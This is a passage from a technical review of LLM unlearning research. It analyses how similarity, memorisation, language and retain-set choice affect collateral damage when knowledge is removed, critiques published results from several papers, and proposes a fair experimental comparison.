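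### Distance between centroids alone

In a control experiment on Llama, Su and colleagues repeated the cross-validation using only the simplest features, those that compare the two centroids. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and observed leakage.

| Method | Centroids only | All 80 features |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| NPO | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| UNDIAL | 0.60 | 0.59 |

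The centroids alone reached about four-fifths of the full correlation with gradient ascent and nearly two-thirds with NPO. With UNDIAL, the other features added nothing to the centroids. Embeddings therefore give a developer much of the available signal for predicting damage, at least for whole sets of passages.

These correlations are much lower than the ones Su and colleagues emphasise, which reach 0.93 for gradient ascent and 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL. Both sets of figures supposedly come from the same cross-validation, yet for UNDIAL on Llama, the full set of features has a rank correlation of 0.59 in one place and at least 0.86 in another.

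The higher figures use the best of the three regressors for each combination, but this is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Even the weakest regressor had an $R^2$ of 0.76 for UNDIAL on Llama, which requires an ordinary correlation of at least 0.87. The paper doesn't explain the difference. A likelier explanation is that the higher figures pool the pairs from many removals, while the control averages over smaller groups, such as the sets evaluated after a single removal. As in the example with three targets, pooling raises the score of a predictor that identifies which removals are most destructive. If pooling is the reason for the gap, the figures between 0.54 and 0.59 are the relevant ones for choosing a retain set, because a developer has only one target to remove.

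### From sets of passages to single items

A proxy can predict the average damage to a set quite well and still be nearly useless for single items. Su and colleagues evaluated sets of 50 passages, and averaging cancels much of what is peculiar to each passage. Suppose all $n$ items in a set have the same similarity score and the rest of their damage varies independently. If the correlation between similarity and damage is $r_{\text{item}}$ for single items, the correlation for set averages is

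$$r_{\text{set}}=\frac{\sqrt{n}\;r_{\text{item}}}{\sqrt{1+(n-1)\,r_{\text{item}}^2}}$$

With 50 items per set, a correlation of 0.10 for single items becomes 0.58 for the averages, and 0.20 becomes 0.82. But a correlation of 0.10 is little help in choosing individual items. If similarity and damage both follow bell curves, a developer who retained the most similar 5% of passages would include about 7% of the most damaged 5%.

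Jin and Ren found correlations for single documents that were even lower. They used their matrix of forgetting during ordinary fine-tuning, and compared each document's forgetting with four measures of its similarity to the new task. These are the results for OLMo-1B:

| Measure | Rank correlation with forgetting |
|---|---|
| Shared words, with rare words counting more | −0.035 |
| Similarity of representations | 0.017 |
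| Inner product of the task's and document's gradients | 0.052 |
| Inner product of the weight change and the document's gradient | −0.009 |

The last result is the most surprising, because for a small enough change in the weights, that inner product equals the change in the document's loss and should predict forgetting almost perfectly. It evidently stops doing so over a whole fine-tuning run. The same may be true of removal methods that change the weights a lot, which would weaken the case for choosing retained items by their gradients.

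Past forgetting predicted damage much better than similarity did. Jin and Ren used an instruction-tuned model's forgetting during other tasks to predict which examples it would forget. Their predictions had an F1 score of 58.2, compared with 6.4 for random guessing. A high F1 score means that a method finds most of the forgotten examples with few false positives. Their method also outperformed an earlier approach that used a language model to learn which examples were related.

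These results do not show that similarity fails to predict damage close to a removed subject. The experiments did not involve removing anything, and most documents in a general web collection have little to do with any one task. The correlations therefore mostly compare distant documents with slightly less distant ones. Su and colleagues' clusters would also differ little in that range.

### Single facts after removal

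Evidence from actual removals gives more support to similarity as a predictor of damage. Xu and colleagues found that removal damaged answers to nearer retained questions more than answers to distant ones, as Dolgova and Stich's squared inner product would suggest. *GONE* also examined single facts, after a removal that combined NPO with training on ten neighbouring facts for each target. For each retained question, it recorded the average cosine similarity to the forget questions and the probability that the altered model assigned to the correct answer.

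| Retained questions | Average cosine similarity | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Least similar quarter | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Most similar quarter | 0.61 | 0.75 |

The most similar questions did worse, but the table doesn't show that they lost more, because it gives only the probabilities after removal. The model may have given those answers lower probabilities to begin with. The probability also may not fall steadily as similarity rises. For Llama-3-8B, the average over all retained questions was 0.852. If the quarters come from the same run, the middle two must have averaged about 0.90, which is higher than the average for the least similar quarter. *GONE* gives no correlation coefficient that would settle this.

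The test also left out most of the close neighbours. In the benchmark, a retained fact must involve a different kind of relation from the removed one, and its answer must be more than three links from the removed answer in the knowledge graph. Only 1.6% of the pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.8. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the items a developer would worry about most.

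*GONE* adds a mathematical argument. Let $z_i$ and $z_j$ be the representations of the removed item and another item, and let $\Delta$ mark the change caused by removal. For a small change in the weights $\theta$,

$$\|\Delta z_j\|\ge\|\Delta z_i\|-L\,\|z_j-z_i\|\,\|\Delta\theta\|$$

where $L$ limits how quickly the effect of a weight change can vary between nearby representations. If the removed item moves by 1 and $L\|\Delta\theta\|=2$, an item at a distance of 0.3 must move by at least 0.4. At a distance of 0.5 or more, the formula guarantees no movement at all.

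This explains why very close neighbours can't stay still, but it doesn't show which items are most at risk. The formula gives only a minimum for the movement, so a distant item might move just as far. The proof doesn't establish a maximum, although the paper's appendix treats $L\|z_j-z_i\|\|\Delta\theta\|$ as one that rises for closer items. That product actually gets smaller as items get closer. A representation can also move without changing the answer.

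### Memorised examples

Two items equally similar to the removed data may be damaged to different degrees because the model memorised only one of them. Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues investigated this with a small translation model, T5-base, in *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods* (2024). They trained it on English and German sentence pairs, including groups of 512 pairs that appeared once, 10 times or 100 times. They then removed one group at a time by gradient ascent and examined its nearest neighbours by embedding distance. About 420 of these were training examples, and between 571 and 591 were sentences the model had never seen.

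They tracked memorisation by comparing the model's loss $L(x)$ on an example with its losses on $n$ unseen sentences $r_1,\dots,r_n$:

$$g(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{L(x)}{L(x)+L(r_j)}$$

A value near one half means the example is no more familiar to the model than an unseen one, and a lower value means the model has memorised it. Baluta and colleagues' *exposure* score compares this value with the value from a model never trained on the example. Exposure fell for the neighbours from the training data but hardly changed for the unseen neighbours. They conclude that removal may affect memorised examples more than merely similar ones.

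But exposure can't detect every kind of damage. If removal doubles the model's loss on every sentence, $g$ stays the same. The unseen neighbours came from the same test data as the comparison sentences, so any harm they shared would cancel out. Such harm probably occurred, because translation quality on the test data dropped quickly during removal. The unseen neighbours also had very little exposure to lose. The experiment shows that removing some memorised sentences makes the model forget similar ones it had also memorised, but it doesn't show that unseen neighbours are safe.

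Another part of the experiment supports the idea that similarity predicts damage. Removing random ten-character strings, which resemble almost nothing the model needs, barely affected translation quality, even when the strings had appeared in training as often as the removed sentences.

Damage may also depend on whether the model learned a fact in pretraining or fine-tuning. *The Dual Nature of Unlearning* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 28,600 facts and finds that fine-tuning the model on the forget data before removal led to 10–50% higher retention. This step doesn't change the text of the facts, so a proxy based on text alone would predict no difference. Benchmarks such as TOFU, which first teach the model the facts to be removed, may therefore understate the damage from removing knowledge learned in pretraining.

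### The same facts in another language

Translations provide another test because they change the words but keep the meaning. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, translated TOFU's questions about invented authors into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They taught Qwen2.5-7B the facts in all five languages, then used DPO to make it refuse questions in one language about a few of these invented authors. Before removal, all its scores were between 88 and 100 out of 100. The table shows how they changed after removal in English.

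| Language of the question | Removed authors | Retained authors |
|---|---|---|
| English | −88 | −3 |
| German | −45 | −1 |
| Turkish | −49 | −1 |
| Russian | −19 | −1 |
| Chinese | −8 | 0 |

When Xiang and colleagues removed facts about some authors in one language, the forgetting often carried over to other languages, but damage to facts about the retained authors mostly did not. Whichever language they used for the removal, retained facts lost 3 to 5 points in that language and at most 2 in any other. A proxy that compares only meaning would give a fact and its translation the same risk, so it would miss this difference.

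The losses are small partly because a KL loss protected the retained facts during removal. However, the KL loss used questions in the language of the removal, and the losses were still largest in that language. This contrast between languages was sharper in a model that had learned the facts only in Turkish. After removal in English, its score on retained authors fell from 11 to 4 in English, but only from 93 to 91 in Turkish. Its Turkish score for the removed authors fell by 55 points.

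One possible reason is that the model learned a habit of refusing in English, which then spread to other English questions. That would resemble the effect of similar wording that Chang and Lee found. The model's internal representations fit this account. A question and its translation had similar representations in the early and middle layers, and removal mainly changed the later layers, where the model prepares its answer in a particular language. A similarity score from a middle layer would therefore place a translation close to the original question, while a score from a late layer would place it farther away. The late-layer score would probably predict damage better here, even if the middle-layer score matches meaning better.

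### What perplexity leaves out

Su and colleagues' regressors predict changes in perplexity, which can miss the loss of a single fact. Suppose only one token in a 200-token passage gives the fact. If removal lowers that token's probability from 0.9 to 0.001 and leaves the others unchanged, the model can no longer produce the fact, but the passage's perplexity rises by only 3.5%. A slight loss of fluency across all 200 tokens could raise perplexity more.

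Xu and colleagues found that, in answers to questions about the facts targeted for removal, the model's predictions changed far more at the tokens that stated the fact than at the surrounding words. If neighbouring facts are damaged in the same way, average perplexity over a passage will understate the harm to them. Measuring the log-probability of the answer alone would avoid this, but someone would first have to label which tokens state the answer.

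Perplexity can also miss a change in behaviour. A model that has learned to refuse every question about a subject might still predict an encyclopedia article on that subject well. Su and colleagues acknowledge that refusals, factual consistency and the model's confidence can change without a matching change in perplexity. They did not test whether the 80 features predict which questions the altered model gets wrong.

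## Testing which retain set protects best

Training on an item protects that item, and sometimes others that rely on the same parameters. Training on the item at greatest risk may protect only that item, so knowing which items a removal will damage isn't enough to decide which to retain.

### Risk and protection

Suppose a developer removes hazardous virology from a model and then tests it on ordinary biology (the numbers here are invented). Without a retain set, the probability of a correct answer falls by 40 percentage points on a question about one obscure virus and by 15 points on a question about how cells copy RNA. Adding the virus question to the retain set restores its 40 points but doesn't improve any other answer. Adding the RNA question instead restores its own 15 points and 10 points on each of six questions about genetics and vaccines, for a total of 75. A ranking by risk puts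 the virus question first, but the RNA question is the better one to retain because it restores more points overall.

Let $D_j$ be the damage to item $j$ without a retain set, and $D_j(s)$ the damage when training retains item $s$. The risk to $s$ is $D_s$. Its protective value is

$$V(s)=\sum_j\left[D_j-D_j(s)\right]$$

Removing the capability once is enough to measure the risk to every item, but measuring how much protection each item provides in the retain set takes another removal run. With 1,000 candidates, that means 1,000 more runs, so in practice researchers compare whole retain sets.

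Xu and colleagues sampled nearby items more often in training because those items were more at risk. Chang and Lee's three-by-three comparison suggests that the items most at risk can differ from the items that protect best when trained on. Training on similarly worded questions preserved knowledge about people in the target's profession better than training on other questions about that profession did.

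### Nearest, random and farthest examples

Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Remain After Forgetting*, changed only the rule for choosing retained examples. Their method, EASE, leaves the original model as it is and corrects its predictions at every token. Two small assistant models supply the correction. The deletion assistant learns the forget set and 40 retained examples, and the compensation assistant learns only the 40. The corrected scores for the next token are

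$$\ell_{\text{EASE}}=\ell_0-\beta^-\ell^-+\beta^+\ell^+$$

where $\ell_0$, $\ell^-$ and $\ell^+$ are the scores from the original model, the deletion assistant and the compensation assistant, and the two $\beta$s are weights. The 40 examples influence both assistants, so their effects should roughly cancel and leave only the forget set's influence to subtract.

Cong and colleagues removed Llama-2-7B's knowledge of 5% of TOFU's invented authors. They chose 40 retain examples either by cosine similarity to the closest forget question or at random. The middle columns show the percentage of word overlap with the correct answers.

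| The 40 examples | Retained questions | Removed questions | Model utility (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar | 79.2 | 36.1 | 0.63 |
| Random | 4.1 | 3.3 | 0.15 |
| Least similar | 3.3 | 2.3 | 0.14 |

A model that scores 3 or 4 on everything has stopped giving useful answers, so its low scores on removed questions don't mean better forgetting. A Llama-3.1-8B model retrained without the same share of authors scored about 41 on the removed questions, because a plausible wrong answer shares many words with the right one.

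The most similar examples came from a pool of 200 candidates. When Cong and colleagues enlarged the pool, the same rule found closer neighbours, and the model's retained behaviour collapsed:

| Candidates | Average similarity of the 40 | Retained questions | Removed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.70 | 79 | 36 |
| 500 | 0.79 | 4 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 0.85 | 5 | 3 |
| 2,000 | 0.88 | 5 | 2 |
| 3,800 | 0.89 | 5 | 2 |

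Their explanation is that closer neighbours strengthen the removal until it damages everything, but their test of set size makes this doubtful. With the pool fixed at 200, the model also collapsed with sets of 10, 20 and 80 examples, scoring between 2.9 and 3.8 on retained questions. The 80 examples were less similar to the target (0.67) than the 40 that worked, so excessive closeness can't be the only cause.

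Of the ten combinations of rule, pool and size in these tests, only the default worked. This is probably not due to chance, because three training runs of the default averaged 79.4 on retained questions with a standard deviation of 2.8. But Cong and colleagues used the same training schedule and $\beta$s in every test. If those settings suit only the default set, any other set would fail, however well it was chosen.

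Another of their comparisons supports the same conclusion. They excluded the half of the pool closest to the target, then picked the 40 examples that most resembled other retained examples. This set shared no examples with the 40 nearest the target, yet the model scored 48.8 on retained questions with it, against 52.5 with the nearest 40. Forget quality, which measures how closely the model's behaviour on the removed questions matches a retrained model's, differed more, at 0.47 with this set and 1.00 with the nearest 40.

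The nearness of the examples greatly affected EASE in one experiment but had little effect on its retention in another. Neither result applies directly to an ordinary retain loss, because EASE uses its nearby examples to train assistants, not to keep the original model from changing.

### How many examples a retain set needs

Ling and colleagues varied the number of examples instead. Their method, RA², resembles RMU, but it moves the activations for forget text towards those of nearby retained text, whereas RMU uses a random direction. They removed hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B, using between 25 and 500 WikiText examples as the retain set. Every run showed the model the same total number of examples, counting repeats, so the model saw each example in the set of 25 twenty times as often as each example in the set of 500. The figures are percentages of correct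 answers.

| Distinct examples | MMLU | MMLU with hazard-related text inserted | MMLU after a hazardous question | MMLU after a hazardous cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 56.6 | 56.7 | 41.8 | 56.3 |
| 250 | 52.9 | 53.2 | 44.2 | 48.4 |
| 100 | 55.9 | 58.3 | 52.0 | 53.1 |
| 50 | 54.9 | 57.4 | 50.1 | 50.0 |
| 25 | 56.0 | 58.1 | 51.8 | 48.4 |

On plain MMLU, 25 examples did about as well as 500. But in a separate test without the retain loss, the score fell to 26.8%, close to guessing. A little general text repeated many times therefore seems enough to prevent a general collapse, at least with this method.

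The other three columns don't fall steadily as the set shrinks. Judging by the gaps between its scores, the last column is probably based on only 64 questions, so its drop from 56.3 to 48.4 is a difference of five answers. The rise after a hazardous question, from 41.8 to about 52, is too large to be chance, since ten runs with all 500 examples gave an error bar of 0.6 points.

That rise might only mean that the smaller sets removed less, since the comparison doesn't include how much hazardous knowledge each model kept. Elsewhere, Ling and colleagues varied the strength of the push on forget text. A weaker push raised the score after a hazardous question from 44.6 to 53.9, but it also raised accuracy on the hazardous questions from 30.6 to 49.7. Unless the models being compared have forgotten equal amounts, we can't tell whether a higher score comes from better protection or weaker removal.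 All the examples also came from WikiText, so the experiment doesn't show how many close neighbours a developer would need.

### When retained items are too close

A linear model like the one Dolgova and Stich analyse shows why close neighbours are expensive to protect. Suppose removal must lower the target's score by $\delta$ while a retained item's score stays the same. If both representations have length 1 and the cosine between them is $c$, the smallest change in the weights that achieves both has length

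$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{1-c^2}}$$

because the change can use only the part of the target's representation that the retained item doesn't share. For $\delta=4$, the length is 4.2 when $c=0.3$, 9.2 when $c=0.9$ and 28.4 when $c=0.99$. The larger changes spread into directions that the removal would otherwise have left alone, where they can harm other items. If training limits the size of the change, the model must keep some of the target or lose some of the neighbour.

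*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) tests this idea on real networks by changing the model while holding the data and the removal method fixed. It applies RMU and two other methods to a suite of models that differ in how much internal structure the forgotten and retained subjects share. The paper reports more collateral damage when the subjects share more structure.

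Retaining closely related facts can also bring the removed knowledge back. According to *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*, training a model to forget that Paris is the capital of France weakened its knowledge that Rome is the capital of Italy about 75% as strongly. The effect was very weak in languages with a different alphabet. The suggested explanation is that the model had mostly stopped understanding the English word "capital" in that context. If so, retaining the question about Italy would restore that understanding, and the model might then answer the question about Paris correctly again. That would show that the training had never removed the fact itself.

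*Rethinking Benign Relearning* found a similar pattern in answers about invented authors. During removal, the loss rose more on the standard phrasing of an answer than on the words that carried the fact. Later training on similarly worded questions quickly restored the phrasing, and the forgotten facts came back with it. The paper proposes changing the forget set by having GPT-4o rewrite each question in varied forms, so that training can't succeed by suppressing a single template. This improved forgetting, retention and resistance to relearning, which suggests that part of the conflict comes from narrow forget data rather than the retained items.

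The order of training may also help. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) first removes the target while protecting only the less related items, then restores the closely related ones with updates constrained to avoid undoing the removal. Including close items does not always weaken a removal. After Peleg and colleagues applied JensUn++ with SUITE's training data, which include very close neighbours, the model revealed none of the target facts about the Challenger disaster.

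### A fair trial

No published experiment compares all the main ways of choosing a retain set under equal conditions. One could run as follows:

1. Choose several targets, one model and one removal method. Collect a large pool of items that the original model answers correctly.
2. Rank the pool for each target by topic, by wording, by closeness inside the model and by measured damage. A trial removal without a retain set supplies the damage ranking.
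3. Divide the pool into training and test halves at random. From the training half, take the top 200 items under each ranking, plus 200 random items. From the test half, take another 200 by each rule.
4. Remove the target with each retain set in turn, and once with none. Give every set the same number of presentations and similar total length.
5. Tune the learning rate and the retain weight separately for each set, with the same number of attempts and on questions outside the final tests.
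6. Compare the models at the same level of forgetting.
7. Repeat everything with at least three seeds.

The researcher should divide the pool before choosing the sets, so that no test question ends up in any retain set. Retain sets for the same target may still share items, so the researcher should publish the overlap. If the topic and internal-closeness sets share 150 of their 200 items, a small difference between their results is weak evidence about either rule.

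The separate tuning in step 5 avoids the weakness in the EASE comparison. A mixed set, such as the one Wang and colleagues use, is also worth testing.

Matching requires a demanding test of forgetting. In Peleg and colleagues' Challenger experiment, direct questions recovered only 4% of the target facts after RMU, but direct and indirect questions together recovered 80%. A researcher who matched models on direct questions alone would have judged the removal nearly complete.

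A trial can also hold the damage equal and compare the forgetting. In a comment under *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*, one of the researchers describes training without retention up to a small, fixed loss of ordinary performance, then checking which technique had removed the most. This works well for comparing removal methods but less well for comparing retain sets, because someone must first decide which damage to hold equal, and damage is what the trial is meant to measure.

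Repeated runs help distinguish real differences from random variation. With a standard deviation of 2.8 points, as in the EASE runs above, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so a three-point gap would be weak evidence of a real difference. Testing six conditions on five targets with three seeds each takes 90 removals, not counting the tuning and the trial removals.

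The tests should include questions that mix removed and retained material. *BLUR* (2025) found that popular methods did poorly on the retained part of such questions. Cong and colleagues wrote 232 of them, each about one removed author and one retained author. In one example, NPO made the model refuse the whole question, although half of it was about an author the model should still have known.

Finally, a researcher would check whether the removed knowledge returns easily by training each altered model further on its own retain set. *SHRED* describes a suitable control, a model that never learned the removed answers, although *SHRED* used 40 of the removed examples for the further training rather than retained ones. The average probability of the removed answers rose by 0.67 in models altered with RMU and by 0.47 in those altered with NPO. It rose by only 0.05 in the control, which is how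 much the new training taught by itself.

### Reading the table

The trial produces a table with a row for each retain set and a column for each kind of held-out test. The numbers below are invented and show the accuracy lost, in percentage points.

| Retained | Random | Topic | Wording | Internal closeness | Measured damage | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 30 | 34 | 36 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
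| Random | 4 | 24 | 28 | 30 | 34 | 24 | 34 |
| Topic | 8 | 10 | 28 | 20 | 24 | 18 | 28 |
| Wording | 7 | 20 | 12 | 22 | 24 | 17 | 24 |
| Internal closeness | 8 | 14 | 24 | 9 | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| Measured damage | 9 | 18 | 20 | 18 | 15 | 16 | 20 |

The diagonal shows how well each set protects new items chosen by the same rule. Here every set has the best score in its own column, so someone who tested each rule only on neighbours chosen by that rule could declare any of them the best.

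The cells off the diagonal show how far protection spreads. Subtracting each from the top cell in its column makes them easier to compare, because some columns have larger losses to begin with. The topic set reduces the loss by an average of 10 points on the four tests chosen by other rules, and the internal-closeness set reduces it by 12.

Internal closeness also has the lowest average loss, but the average depends on which tests the researcher includes. If the topic and internal-closeness tests contain many of the same questions, the average counts those questions twice. If there is data on how often users ask each kind of question, weighting the columns by that frequency would be more useful.

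The measured-damage set has the smallest worst-cell loss, at 20 points. A hospital that needs ordinary virology might accept a slightly worse average to avoid a severe loss in one area. The worst of several noisy results tends to look worse than it is, so the researcher should rerun the leading sets with new seeds before choosing between worst-cell losses of 20 and 24 points. The measured-damage set may also need updating, because repairing one group of failures can be followed by failures elsewhere, as in Ko and colleagues' repeated repairs.

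### Removal without a retain set

*SHRED* removes knowledge using only the forget set. It starts from the observation that names, dates and other specific details are usually the least predictable words in a passage. The method works in four steps:

1. The original model predicts every token in the forget text.
2. SHRED marks the half of the tokens with the lowest probabilities.
3. At each marked token, it builds a target distribution that rules out the memorised token. At every other token, it keeps the original predictions.
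4. It trains the model to match these targets.

The ordinary words in the forget text thus serve as a small retain set. Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues had already limited the forget loss to tokens specific to the target in *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (2025), but they still trained on retained data.

SHRED has the practical advantage that developers don't have to collect retain data, so the model can't become biased towards the subject of that data. On TOFU, SHRED's overall utility score rose above the original model's, but the separate scores are less favourable. Every row of the table except the last gives the average probability of the correct answer, and CEU is a method that trains on retained data.

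| Questions about | Original | Retrained | CEU | SHRED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained invented authors | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Real authors | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| World facts | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Overall utility | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

SHRED lost a quarter of the probability on the other invented authors, which it should have kept. The overall score still rose because training on invented authors had suppressed the model's knowledge of the real world, and SHRED partly reversed this. A deployed model without that training might gain nothing. CEU's 0.99 probably overstates its protection, since TOFU normally tests retention on the training questions. That doesn't change SHRED's loss, which a developer would have missed without testing the other invented authors separately.

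When the target is a whole field, SHRED can also miss parts of it, because it can suppress only what appears in the forget text. The texts supplied with WMDP, for example, don't cover every concept in the benchmark's questions.

*CURaTE* leaves the model unchanged. It stores an embedding of each item that someone has asked to remove, compares each new question with the stored embeddings, and refuses to answer when the cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. Adding requests took 0.04 seconds per stage, compared with about 3 to 5.5 minutes for the methods that retrained the model. But the knowledge stays in the weights, so anyone who can run the model without the filter can still get it.

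CURaTE's errors fall mainly on questions that resemble the ones it blocks. After it blocked all of TruthfulQA's questions, the score on similar-looking questions that it should have answered fell from 0.70 to 0.59, while the score on a general common-sense test fell only from 0.83 to 0.81.

CURaTE doesn't need a retain set for each request, but it too needs carefully chosen neighbours before deployment. Its developers trained the embedding model on pairs of questions with similar wording but different meanings, so that the filter would learn to let near-misses through. With these pairs, 90% of the questions it flagged belonged to the forget set. When random questions replaced them, the figure was 58%, lower than the 78% for the embedding model without any extra training.

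### Using retained items to block harmful updates

*Disruption masking* uses retained examples to decide which weights a removal may change. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) compares two gradients for each weight, one from the unlearning loss ($g_u$) and one from the retain loss ($g_r$). It changes a weight only where the two gradients point the same way, so the gradient it uses is

$$g=g_u\cdot\mathbf{1}[\,g_u\,g_r>0\,]$$

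where the bracketed term is 1 if the product is positive and 0 if it isn't.

Suppose three weights have unlearning gradients of 0.4, −0.2 and 0.3, and retain gradients of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2. The two gradients have opposite signs for the second weight, so the mask leaves that weight unchanged. For a small step of size $\eta$, the full unlearning update would raise the retain loss by about $0.06\eta$, while the masked update would lower it by about $0.10\eta$. The method takes the retain signs from a running total of recent retain gradients to avoid relying on one small batch.

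The argument for masking is that pretraining has already tuned the weights closely, so it is easier to avoid damage than to find and repair it. The full method, which also simulates, during training, attempts to relearn the removed knowledge, outperformed TAR by 40%. Removing the part of the unlearning gradient that lay along the retain gradient also helped, but less than masking.

The choice of retained examples still matters in disruption masking, because the mask doesn't block an update that harms only an unsampled subject. An example very close to the target may have gradients opposed to the unlearning gradient on almost every weight, which would block most of the removal. Even for the sampled examples, the calculation holds only for small steps and average loss, so one retained fact can get worse while the others improve. The test set therefore needs close neighbours and unrelated subjects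 that were not used to build the mask.
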